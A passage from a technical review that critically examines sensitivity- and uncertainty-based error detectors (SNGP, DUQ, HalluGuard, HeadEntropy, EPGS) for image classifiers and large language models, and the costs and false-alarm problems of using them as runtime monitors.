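TULiP improved on entropy in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points. According to the paper, TULiP ranked first or second for similar images on every data set, but on CIFAR-100 three other methods had a higher AUROC. ODIN did worse than plain confidence in every comparison on similar images, but better in three of the four on clearly different images.

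The best method on one network can fail on another. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, ASH, which removes many of a late layer's activations, scored 0.957 on images clearly unlike the training data. With newer, more accurate weights for the same architecture, it scored 0.299, far below chance, while TULiP scored 0.744.

### Controlling sensitivity during training

An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on an input's distance from the decision boundary, not its distance from the training data, as Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. Their method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), aims to make confidence fall as inputs get farther from the training data. This requires hidden layers that roughly preserve distances between inputs, and an output layer that uses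 the resulting hidden representations to measure an input's distance from the training examples.

The second requirement is a limit on sensitivity from both sides. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂, the hidden representation h should satisfy

L₁‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂‖x₁ − x₂‖.

The upper limit on sensitivity prevents the network from greatly amplifying trivial changes in the input. The lower limit prevents feature collapse, in which the network gives an unfamiliar input the same representation as a familiar one. A hidden layer with 512 outputs cannot preserve every possible change to an image of 3,072 numbers, so at best the lower limit holds among realistic images, which vary in far fewer ways.

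SNGP enforces these limits in residual networks, where each block adds a correction to its input. Spectral normalization caps the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which limits how much the correction can change as the input changes. If the correction changes by at most 0.1 per unit of input change, the block multiplies distances between inputs by a factor of 0.9 to 1.1. Ten such blocks multiply them by a factor of 0.35 to 2.6.

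SNGP's output layer is an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training examples. With a single noise-free example and the similarity function that Liu and colleagues use, the variance at distance d in the hidden layer is 1 − e^(−d²). It is 0 at the example, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. SNGP shrinks the logits as this variance grows, so its predictions become less confident far from the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP among the strongest single-network methods, with OOD detection as good as a deep ensemble's.

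*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which replaces softmax with distances. Each class has a central point in the hidden space. The network predicts the class with the nearest centre, and a large distance to that centre signals an unfamiliar input. During training, a penalty applies to the gradient, with respect to the input, of the sum of the input's similarities to all the centres. It pushes the length of this gradient towards 1, from above and below.

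In a two-dimensional test, a penalty that only limited large gradients gave much worse uncertainty estimates than a two-sided penalty, which also discourages small ones. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why the two-sided penalty works. It controls a single gradient, so the network could still be insensitive to changes in every direction perpendicular to it.

DUQ has been harder to scale up. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training it on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet at first failed to produce a reasonable model. The paper attributes the failure to the gradient penalty and replaces it with spectral normalization.

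SNGP and DUQ control sensitivity during training, but they base their warning score for a new input on distance. Their success is not evidence that the Jacobian's size would make a good score. If the limits worked perfectly, with L₁ and L₂ both close to 1, every input would have nearly the same sensitivity in the hidden layer, so that sensitivity could not be used to rank them.

### The objection to detectors built on classifiers

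Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that small improvements cannot fix detectors built on ordinary classifiers. Scores based on hidden features measure whether the network's representation is unusual, and scores based on logits measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source.

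In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then shown dogs. The network had learned to tell cats from vehicles, which did not require any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. Its representations of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats. A standard feature score, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

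Logits are an unreliable sign of unfamiliar inputs because a network can be unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network is rightly unsure which label to choose. Logit scores distinguished these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The network was also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which match none of its classes, as it was about normal images.

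There are several possible replies, and Li and colleagues examine the main ones:

- **Use larger models.** This helps, but slowly. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on examples of both normal and OOD features, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with the largest model they tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 0.05 short of perfect on a difficult set of new classes. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better.
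- **Use ensembles or Bayesian methods.** Li and colleagues answer that disagreement between models disappears with unlimited training data, although OOD inputs still exist. Their experiment supports this for a linear layer on fixed features. The argument is weaker for deep ensembles, since large networks can agree wherever there are training data and still disagree elsewhere.
- **Train on examples of OOD inputs.** Teaching a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about such examples improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes. But it also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the *known* classes. Adding an explicit "other" class worked only when the new inputs resembled the training examples of that class. With cups and skyscrapers as "other", a network that knew keyboards and porcupines rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
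- **Model the training data directly.** Even a perfect model of the training data can be a worse detector than a bad one. Suppose normal inputs have mean 0, OOD inputs have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. Flagging inputs that are improbable under the correct model of the normal data gives an AUROC of 0.86. If we wrongly place the normal mean very far below zero, the score simply flags large values, and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

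These detectors can still be useful, although the objection shows that they offer no guarantee. Many of the AUROCs in the OpenOOD table are between 0.8 and 0.9, well above chance, and an operator who knows what kinds of unfamiliar input to expect can test a detector on those inputs.

The objection applies only partly to input Jacobians, because two inputs with identical features can have different Jacobians, as the example with x³ − x showed. The overlap between dogs and cats therefore doesn't prove that a Jacobian score would fail. But nothing in the training makes the Jacobian larger or smaller for dogs than for cats, so there is no particular reason to expect the score to succeed.

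### Unfamiliar, wrong or easily changed

Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe a toy problem that helps to separate three properties of a prediction. Two measurements, x₁ and x₂, both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data. The true class is normally the sign of x₁, but random noise occasionally flips it. The best classifier predicts the sign of x₁ and ignores x₂. The input (1, 1000) is extremely unusual, and whether this matters depends on what x₂ is:

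| Input | Unfamiliar | Wrong | Easily changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), usual class | no | no | no |
| (1, 0), class flipped by noise | no | yes | no |
| (0.01, 0), usual class | no | no | yes |
| (1, 1000), where x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet | yes | no | no |
| (1, 1000), where x₂ is a medical reading that changes the diagnosis at extreme values | yes | yes | no |

The linearized distance flags only the third row, where the prediction is correct. The classifier's derivative with respect to x₂ is zero everywhere, so the value of 1,000 cannot affect any score based on its input Jacobian. A detector that measures distance from the training data would flag the last two rows, but its output would not show which prediction is wrong.

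In practice, many unfamiliar inputs fit the fourth row. Li and colleagues point out that a hospital may want a model to handle images from another hospital's scanner, not just flag them. An OOD benchmark that counts flagging such images as a success could therefore give a higher score to a monitor that raises alarms about correct predictions.

One option is to report separate scores for unfamiliarity, ambiguity and sensitivity. *probly* (2026) describes deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which measures unfamiliarity by how rare an input's hidden features are in the training data, and ambiguity between classes by the entropy of the softmax output. Spectral normalization helps keep the features of different inputs apart. A sensitivity score could be added to identify predictions that a small change in the input would alter. None of the three scores would detect the error in the second row,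 because its input is identical to the one in the first.

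## Do these measures work on large language models?

Large language models often state wrong answers as fluently as correct ones. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* tested five models on trivia questions and counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the reference answer. Accuracy ranged from 33% for Qwen3-1.7B to 69% for Qwen3-32B, so there were many errors for a warning score to detect.

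All the experiments below use open-weight models, with 117 million to 70 billion parameters, because computing the scores requires access to a model's internals. These experiments don't show whether the results hold for the leading closed models.

### What counts as a small change to a text

A language model reads text as a sequence of discrete tokens, and changing even one can matter a lot. Deleting "not", for example, should usually reverse the answer. A derivative requires values that can change gradually, so researchers shift the embeddings or the hidden states between layers. The model can process any such vector, but most shifted vectors don't correspond to text that a user could type. Paraphrasing the input produces real text with the same meaning, but it doesn't give a derivative, and the size of the numerical change is hard to control.

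A shift that looks tiny may be large relative to the embedding it changes. In Llama-3-8B, each embedding has 4,096 coordinates and a length of only about 0.45, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per coordinate adds up to 14% of that length, according to figures from Liew and colleagues.

Another problem is that the output's wording can change while its meaning stays the same. Suppose someone asks for the world's first teletext service, and the model is equally likely to begin with "Ceefax" or "The first service was Ceefax". The margin between the two opening tokens is zero, so the linearized distance is also zero, even though both answers mean the same thing. Conversely, replacing "Ceefax" with "Oracle", a rival service, changes only one word but makes the answer false.

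A language model also writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift can change which one the model picks and everything after it. *HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids these jumps in its theory by averaging over the answers that the model might give. Suppose the model answers either "Ceefax" or "Oracle", and the numbers 1 and 0 represent their meanings. The average is then the probability of "Ceefax", which changes smoothly. The Jacobian of this average is well defined, but estimating it would require many sampled answers for every direction of change.

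### What a language model's Jacobians look like

Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. The Jacobian of a layer describes how a small shift in this vector before the layer changes the vector after it. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed these Jacobians on 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Each Jacobian is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix for Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, which have 32 layers each, and a 2,560 by 2,560 matrix for Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42.

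A matrix of the larger size has 16.8 million entries, and automatic differentiation needs about one backward pass per row. Covering all 32 layers for one token therefore takes about as much computation as 4,096 backward passes through the whole model. Doing this for one token in each of 1,000 passages would produce 32,000 matrices, which would fill about 2 terabytes.

Fernando and Guitchounts took the vector of each passage's last token and ran it alone through each layer. Attention then has only one token to attend to, so its weight is always 1. The Jacobians are exact for that calculation, but they do not show how the other tokens in the passage affect the result. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the full Jacobian of one layer would have 10,000 times as many entries, although almost half would be zero because a token cannot affect earlier ones.

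The layers stretch some directions far more than others. In Llama's first five layers, the largest singular value is about a million times the smallest. This ratio falls to between 100 and 1,000 in the middle layers, then rises to between 100,000 and a million in the last twelve.

About 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, so the layers rotate vectors as well as stretch them. This alone is not evidence of anything the model has learned, because a matrix of the same size made of independent normal random numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, and nearly 99% of its eigenvalues also come in complex pairs.

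Singular values make a better warning score than eigenvalues, because a matrix can have small eigenvalues and still stretch some vectors a lot. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has two eigenvalues of 0.5, as if it halved every vector, but its largest singular value is about 10. In trained models, this gap between eigenvalues and singular values is largest in the early layers. It is smaller in later layers because the unchanged copy of the input that every layer passes on makes up more of the layer's output.

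Multiplying the layers' Jacobians together shows how a shift at the first layer affects the last. A few directions dominate the product. Fernando and Guitchounts measure this by the effective rank, which is e raised to the entropy of the squared singular values after they are scaled to sum to one. If n singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is n. The effective rank was 6.7 for Llama and 5.9 for Gemma. OLMo's was about 326 before training and about 42 after. The calculation keeps at most 512 directions, which limits the untrained figure, so the true fall may be more than eightfold.

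The effective rank does not count the directions that survive, so it does not support their conclusion that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions survive to the end. For example, singular values of 10, 1 and 1 have an effective rank of 1.1, even though changes in all three directions reach the end without shrinking. A low effective rank does show that random noise can miss most of the sensitivity. If seven equally strong directions carried the whole effect, a random shift would have only about 4% of the effect of an equally long shift along one of them.

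The WikiText passages contain no questions, so these spectra cannot show whether wrong answers have unusual Jacobians. Three detectors from 2026 come closer to testing that, though none of them computes the Jacobian of the output with respect to the input.

### What a new detector has to beat

The simplest alternatives to Jacobian measures are the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its own answer and the entropy over possible next tokens. Both are available from a single run, but they also depend on wording, since a model that strongly favors one answer may still split its probability among several ways to phrase it.

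Semantic entropy removes that effect. The model answers the question several times, another model groups the answers by meaning, and the score is the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten answers name Ceefax, in any wording, and three name Oracle, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten name the same service, the entropy is zero, whichever one it is. This example uses the discrete version, which counts answers. The original also weights them by probability.

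An activation probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states, using answers labelled right or wrong. It could in principle learn to separate confident errors from facts, but it may also learn patterns peculiar to its training questions. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* reports that a probe on the final layer's hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.868 on new questions from the data set it was trained on. The average was 0.62 on other data sets, according to the paper's appendix.

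The labels that mark answers as right or wrong can contain errors. Counting the words that an answer shares with a reference answer takes little compute, but it can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong. Using another language model to judge the answers handles paraphrases better but adds that model's own mistakes.

### HalluGuard: a Jacobian in theory

Zeng and colleagues split the error of an answer into two parts. The "data-driven" part is the distance between the correct meaning and the average meaning of the answers the model might give. The "reasoning-driven" part is the distance between that average and the answer it gave. Their upper bound on the reasoning-driven part contains the factor e^(βT) − 1, where T is the number of tokens and β limits how fast a disturbance can grow per token. If a disturbance grows by 10% at every token, it is 117 times as large after 50 tokens.

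That is a worst case, because it requires every step to stretch the direction that earlier steps stretched most. This alignment is rare, at least between layers. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the directions in which one layer produces its largest changes barely overlap with the directions to which the next layer is most sensitive.

Zeng and colleagues consider the step-by-step Jacobians of a model with billions of parameters intractable, so they propose a substitute:

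HalluGuard = det K + log σ_max − log κ².

K is a neural tangent kernel, a matrix that compares the parameter Jacobians of several slightly different cases. Its determinant is meant to measure how well the model can represent the right answer. σ_max is the largest singular value of any single step's Jacobian, and κ is K's largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest.

The signs in this formula are hard to reconcile with the theory. The limit on the data-driven error derived in the paper's main text falls as the determinant grows, but the limit in the appendix theorem rises. The other two terms also conflict, because a large σ_max and a large κ both indicate instability, yet one raises the score and the other lowers it. A high score therefore cannot consistently mean either "reliable" or "unreliable".

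The experiments also compute something simpler than the formula. The model writes ten answers to each question. For each answer, the method takes the hidden state of the last token at the middle layer and clips extreme values. It then builds K from these states using small projection layers that Zeng and colleagues trained, whereas a real tangent kernel would need gradients with respect to the weights. The method measures how widely the answers spread in the model's internal representation, which an earlier method called Inside also scores, although Zeng and colleagues argue that the ten samples act as natural disturbances of the main answer.

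Zeng and colleagues computed true step-by-step Jacobians for the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters. They report that the last two terms of the score tracked those Jacobians closely over 18 steps.

They tested HalluGuard on nine models and ten benchmarks. The table gives AUROCs for RAGTruth, a test of whether answers stick to the documents supplied. The first figure in each cell uses word-overlap labels, and the second uses labels from a language model acting as judge:

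| Model | HalluGuard | Inside | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.66 | 0.70 / 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.66 / 0.53 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.52 |

HalluGuard does best with either kind of label, but switching to the judge's labels lowers its score by 9 to 17 percentage points and leaves it only slightly ahead of Inside on Mistral-7B. Zeng and colleagues also compared it with SAPLMA, a probe trained on hidden states. HalluGuard's AUROC was 1 to 4 points higher across five models and three benchmarks.

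The score can also improve answers. When Zeng and colleagues used it to choose between partial solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on the MATH-500 problems rose from 72.7% to 81.0%. The best alternative, a score calculated from the logits, reached 78.0%. HalluGuard therefore contains useful information, but these results do not show that the information comes from local sensitivity.

### Attention that training could still change

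An attention head gives every earlier token a score and uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. If p is the list of weights, the Jacobian of the weights with respect to the scores is diag(p) − ppᵀ, and the sum of its diagonal entries is

trace = 1 − Σ pᵢ².

Weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a trace of 0.06, while four equal weights give 0.75. The method, called HeadEntropy, averages this trace over the tokens and then over all the heads. It needs no differentiation because the model has already produced the weights.

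With two tokens, the trace is 2p(1 − p), the same factor that links sensitivity after softmax to confidence. The trace likewise measures how concentrated the attention is. It does not include how a prompt change affects the scores or how the weights affect the answer.

*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* uses training to explain why the trace is related to correctness. Further training would easily change a head whose attention is spread out, so the paper treats that attention as unsettled and the answer as less well grounded in the training data. It acknowledges that the size of the actual change also depends on the gradient that reaches the head.

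The paper tested this idea by using 1,000 trivia questions, paired with their correct answers, to compare five stages in the training of OLMo-2-1B. Where the correct answer had become much more probable from one stage to the next, the trace fell below that of the control questions, by a pooled average of 0.0035. So attention sharpens slightly as a model learns a true answer, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when it learns a false one.

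The detector itself had a mean AUROC of 0.736 over five data sets covering trivia, multi-step questions, medicine, fact checking and mathematics. It did best in mathematics (0.88) and worst in fact checking (0.63). The average over models hides a failure:

| Model | HeadEntropy | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.576 |
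| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.706 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.723 |

Llama was the only one of the five models that did not write out its reasoning before answering. The paper leaves the reason for Llama's poor result open, but length is one possible explanation. A head that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens has a trace of 1 − 1/n, so going from 100 tokens to 500 raises the trace by 0.008, more than twice the effect in the training experiment. If models reason for longer before they get a question wrong, the score could partly reflect length, which the paper does not use as a baseline.

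In the same paper, a probe trained on the separate values for each head had an AUROC of 0.867 on familiar data sets, level with the hidden-state probe. On unfamiliar ones it scored about 0.74, no better than the untrained average. The main text also reports that the untrained average matches a hidden-state probe on unfamiliar data, at 0.739, but the appendix lists the hidden-state probe at 0.62. The higher figure probably belongs to the head probe.

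### Noise in the embeddings

Liew and colleagues compare gradients with and without noise in the prompt. Their score, called embedding-perturbed gradient sensitivity (EPGS), takes four steps:

1. Let the model answer, and find the key name in the answer with a separate tool. In "Inception was directed by Christopher Nolan", this is "Christopher Nolan".
2. Compute the training loss for the name alone, as if it were correct, and take the gradient g with respect to the weights of the last transformer block.
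3. Add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the prompt and compute the gradient again. Call this g′.
4. Calculate ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′)), where the cosine is that of the angle between the two gradients.

If the noise leaves the gradient's direction unchanged, the score is zero. If it turns the gradient by 90 degrees, the score is ‖g‖.

Liew and colleagues tested EPGS on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with three sets of factual questions and one of arithmetic problems. EPGS had the highest AUROC in all 12 comparisons when labels were based on similarity of meaning, with values from 0.69 to 0.97. On trivia questions with Llama-3-8B, it reached 0.81, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. It ranked first in only six of the 12 comparisons when labels were based on shared words. On newer Qwen and Gemma models with up to 14 billion parameters, it ranked first in six of nine comparisons.

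At the default setting, the length of the noise in these tests was 14 times that of the embeddings in Llama-3-8B and 47 times in Mistral-7B, so it swamped the prompt. In Liew and colleagues' results, the AUROC stayed within 3 points on Llama-3-8B between noise levels of 0.001 and 1, but it ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 for Llama-2-7B on one data set. They nevertheless say that the result varies by less than 2% between those noise levels, and they infer that the sharpness they measure is a large-scale feature of the model.

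A simpler explanation is that the ranking comes mostly from the first factor, ‖g‖, which does not depend on the noise. As with GraN, the length of the gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is now the probability of a token in the name. All else being equal, the gradient is about 20 times as long at a probability of 0.8 as at 0.99. EPGS may therefore work largely because the model gives wrong names a lower probability. The paper compares EPGS with the entropy of the whole answer but not with the probability of the name, and it reports no results for ‖g‖ alone. Restricting the loss to the name clearly helps, because AUROC fell by up to 8 points without this step.

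The supporting theorem does not settle the question because it assumes that training has reduced the gradient for this answer to zero. In that case, ‖g‖ and every score would be zero.

### Repeated, confident errors

In one example from Liew and colleagues, Llama-3-8B repeatedly gives the wrong answer "Oracle" to a question about teletext. Errors like this are the hardest to detect because the model's answers show no sign of uncertainty.

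When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the whole error is data-driven in the terms of Zeng and colleagues. The average answer is wrong and no single answer departs from it, so a limit on how disturbances grow is irrelevant. If all ten sampled answers are identical, so are their hidden states, and every entry of K is the squared length of the same vector. HalluGuard then has only that number to distinguish a repeated falsehood from a repeated fact. HeadEntropy has a similar weakness, because a model may have learned a false association as firmly as a true one. Neither paper reports results for repeated errors separately.

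Liew and colleagues propose that a fact that appeared in many contexts during training depends on many weights at once, so a small change to the weights barely affects the loss. In their account, a memorized error depends on fewer weights, so the loss curves sharply. They measured this curvature for 50 correct and 50 wrong answers to trivia questions, all of which the model gave consistently and with a probability above 80%. The average curvature was 2.5 times as large for the wrong answers.

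Confidence could account for this gap. For two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This is about 16 times as large at a probability of 0.8 as at 0.99. The right answers might have had probabilities closer to 0.99. Ruling this out would require comparing right and wrong answers with the same probability.

For a larger test, they sampled five answers to each question and kept the questions on which the answers largely agreed. These are the AUROCs:

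| Model and questions | EPGS | Semantic entropy | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

EPGS is ahead in every row, but the last column shows that the test is easier than it appears. If all the answers to each question had the same meaning, discrete semantic entropy would always be zero and its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, so the scores in that column mean that some disagreement remains. Five samples are also a weak filter. A model that gives its most common answer 80% of the time will repeat it in all five samples about a third of the time, but in all 15 samples only 4% of the time. Under the stricter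 15-sample test of Tan and colleagues, semantic entropy did slightly worse than chance on one set of questions.

The curvature argument also suggests where EPGS may fail. A rare fact that appeared only once or twice in the training data may depend on few weights, and Liew and colleagues accept that EPGS may flag such facts. They consider this caution desirable when mistakes could have serious consequences. By the same reasoning, a popular misconception that appears in many contexts should look like well-established knowledge.

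TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, comes closest to testing this. EPGS had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.70 there on the three main models, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 on HaluEval, a more general benchmark of false answers. It still beat semantic entropy, which ranged from 0.42 to 0.55. The score used by Inside did far worse, at 0.35 to 0.39, so the hidden states tended to be *less* spread out for wrong answers than for right ones. But when Zeng and colleagues tested Inside on the same questions, using different labels and a slightly different model (an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B), it reached about 0.63, so wrong answers tended to have the greater spread.

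## Can a deployed system use them as a runtime monitor?

The experiments so far have ranked predictions on test sets with known answers. Runtime monitoring is harder because the system must decide about each new input before anyone knows the right answer, and quickly enough for the decision to matter.

### From a score to an action

Suppose an operator monitors the toy model with the linearized distance and wants an alarm whenever that distance is below 0.3. For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −0.2, this happens:

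1. The model runs and predicts class A with a margin of 1.
2. The monitor computes the margin's gradient and, from it, the distance of 0.196.
3. Since 0.196 is below 0.3, the monitor raises an alarm.
4. The system withholds the prediction and takes some other action.

At x₁ = 3 the distance is 0.87, so the system accepts the prediction.

The other action depends on the application. A hospital can defer a doubtful scan to a radiologist, a factory can fall back on a slower inspection method, and a robot can stop. A car has little time for any of these. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) considers a car that processes ten images per second and keeps missing an object until its monitor detects the error. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres between images.

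Cheng and colleagues also explain why the monitor can only look for errors indirectly. An ordinary safety monitor can measure the quantity it guards, such as a temperature, but no sensor can directly detect whether there really is a pedestrian in the image. The monitor can instead compare several sensors, apply physical knowledge, check that successive predictions are consistent, or examine how the network reached its decision, as a sensitivity score does.

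### What each score costs

A forward pass runs the model once. A backward pass starts from one output and computes its derivatives with respect to all the inputs, which typically takes one to two times as long as a forward pass. The table gives the work that each score adds to the prediction itself:

| Score | Extra work per input | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finite difference in one direction | 1 forward pass | numerical outputs |
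| Gradient of one margin | 1 backward pass | weights |
| Full logit Jacobian | 1 backward pass per output | weights |
| Largest singular value by power iteration | about 1 forward and 1 backward pass per round | weights |
| Certified bound | seconds to minutes, even for small networks | weights and a supported architecture |

A finite difference compares the outputs before and after a small change to the input. In the toy model, raising x₁ from 1 to 1.01 raises B's logit by 0.0402, which gives a slope of 4.02, close to the true derivative of 4. The method works even when the interface hides the weights, but each extra run covers only one direction. Reconstructing the full Jacobian for a 3,072-number photograph would take 3,072 extra runs, but a few random directions are enough for a rough estimate of its Frobenius norm.

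The method can fail if the interface rounds the probabilities it returns. At x₁ = 3, a step of 0.01 changes the toy model's confidence by at most about 0.00001, so an interface that rounds to two decimal places would show no change. If the interface returns only the predicted class, the operator can still count how often noise changes the class, but this usually takes many runs.

Power iteration finds the largest singular value without computing the whole Jacobian. Each round multiplies a direction by J and then by its transpose, which turns it towards the most sensitive direction. In the toy model, starting from a change in x₁ alone gives an estimate of 5, then 6.67 after one round and 6.71 after two, which is correct to two decimals. The method saves thousands of passes for a network that reconstructs an image with thousands of pixels, but it saves little for a classifier with ten classes,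 because ten backward passes give the full Jacobian.

Computing one margin gradient is fast enough for most uses. Yan and Weng's fast distance estimate slowed their classifier by only about 13%, and batching makes the Taylor estimator of average-case robustness fast as well. Certified bounds are too slow for moving vehicles. Shi and colleagues needed 5 seconds for their smallest image network, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in that time. Language-model detectors that sample several answers multiply the computation needed for every reply.

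### When most alarms are false

Suppose a model processes a million inputs and gets 1% of them wrong. A monitor that catches 80% of the errors and falsely flags 10% of the correct predictions would flag 8,000 errors and 99,000 correct predictions, so only about 7.5% of its 107,000 alarms would be real.

| Errors caught | Correct predictions flagged | Alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
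| 80% | 10% | 107,000 | 7.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 109,000 | 9.2% |
| 80% | 1% | 17,900 | 45% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% raises the share of alarms that flag real errors sixfold, while catching every error barely improves it. When errors are rare, improving a monitor therefore mainly means reducing false alarms. This is difficult with a sensitivity score because many correct predictions lie near a decision boundary.

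The first monitor in the table may still be worth using. It reduces the error rate among accepted predictions from 1% to 0.22%, and a reviewer finds one error in about 13 alarms instead of one in 100 random checks. But at 30 seconds each, reviewing the alarms takes about 890 hours. That might be acceptable for a document archive, but this many false alarms would be unacceptable in a car that brakes at every alarm.

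A much larger share of alarms was correct in one test on German traffic signs. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), the monitor flagged 4.58% of the images, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those. At least 2.5% of all the network's predictions were therefore wrong, so errors were more common than in the example above. The two percentages do not show how many errors the monitor missed.

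### Setting a threshold and keeping it valid

Operators usually set a threshold by choosing an acceptable false alarm rate and finding the score that gives that rate on correct predictions, as Liu and colleagues did for robustness radii. This method needs no examples of errors, but without them the operator cannot tell how many errors the monitor will catch.

A system that makes many predictions in a row needs a stricter threshold. If the monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step and the steps are independent, 63% of faultless runs with 100 steps will contain at least one false alarm. *ReAP* (2026), a failure monitor for robots, sets its thresholds on successful runs and lets them vary during a task, because scores can rise and fall even when nothing goes wrong. One option sets a separate limit for each moment, and another sets a band for the whole run. ReAP raises an alarm if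 its score for present failure or its score for future risk crosses the threshold for that score. If each score had a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate could be as high as 10%.

A fixed threshold can produce a different false-alarm rate when the data change. Suppose the scores of correct predictions follow a normal distribution and 10% of them exceed the threshold. If dirt on a camera lens raises every score by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to 22%. If a change in lighting lowers the scores by the same amount, the rate falls to about 4%, but the monitor may also miss more errors.

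The scores also drift when the model changes. Retraining can rescale the logits, which invalidates a threshold on the length of the margin's gradient. This rescaling doesn't affect the linearized distance, because the margin and its gradient change by the same factor, but the distance does change if the new version scales its inputs differently. Compressing a model for a small device can cause a worse problem. If the device rounds the network's internal values, the function becomes a staircase like the one in Goodfellow's counterexample, and its exact derivative is zero almost everywhere.

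One remedy is to update the threshold during operation. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) does this for robots in simulation, with a target of 10% false alarms. Across its sets of tasks, 8.2% to 8.9% of successful runs set off a false alarm, compared with 8.2% to 23.2% under an earlier method's fixed thresholds. But when several conditions changed at once, the false-alarm rate with updated thresholds rose to between 19% and 37%.

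The monitor caught far more failures when it learned only from successful runs. When it updated its threshold after every run, including failures, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but it flagged only 29% of the failing runs. When it learned only from successes, it flagged 94%. The high scores of failing runs may have pushed the threshold up until other failing runs no longer exceeded it. Learning only from successes requires someone or something to establish afterwards which runs succeeded. This is easier for a robot that has to put a cup on a shelf than for a classifier whose errors nobody discovers.

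A small calibration set also limits how low the false-alarm rate can be set. The same paper had only five calibration runs on a physical robot, too few for a 10% rate. A sixth run similar to those five has a one-in-six chance of scoring highest, so even a threshold equal to the highest of the five scores would give a false-alarm rate of about 17%.

A recent industrial case shows how hard it is to reuse one machine's threshold on another. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (Potts, Hackney and colleagues, 2026) predicts the nitrogen oxide emissions of 57 gas turbines, only one of which had emissions measurements. Its trust score, which does not use a Jacobian, combines the network's own confidence, the disagreement between several networks, the total predicted uncertainty and the distance from the training data. A second model turns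 these into an expected error.

On the labelled turbine, 99% of the predictions counted as high-trust, with an average error of 0.22, compared with 0.77 for medium-trust ones. Only four predictions were low-trust, too few to judge that category. On the other turbines, the high-trust share fell to 45%. A drop is sensible in unfamiliar conditions, but without measurements nobody can check whether the predictions still rated high-trust are accurate. The second model consists of decision trees, which extrapolate poorly beyond the errors in their training data, so it may underestimate much larger errors on other turbines.

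An attacker can also craft inputs that look stable to a monitor.

### A Lipschitz monitor on a model racecar

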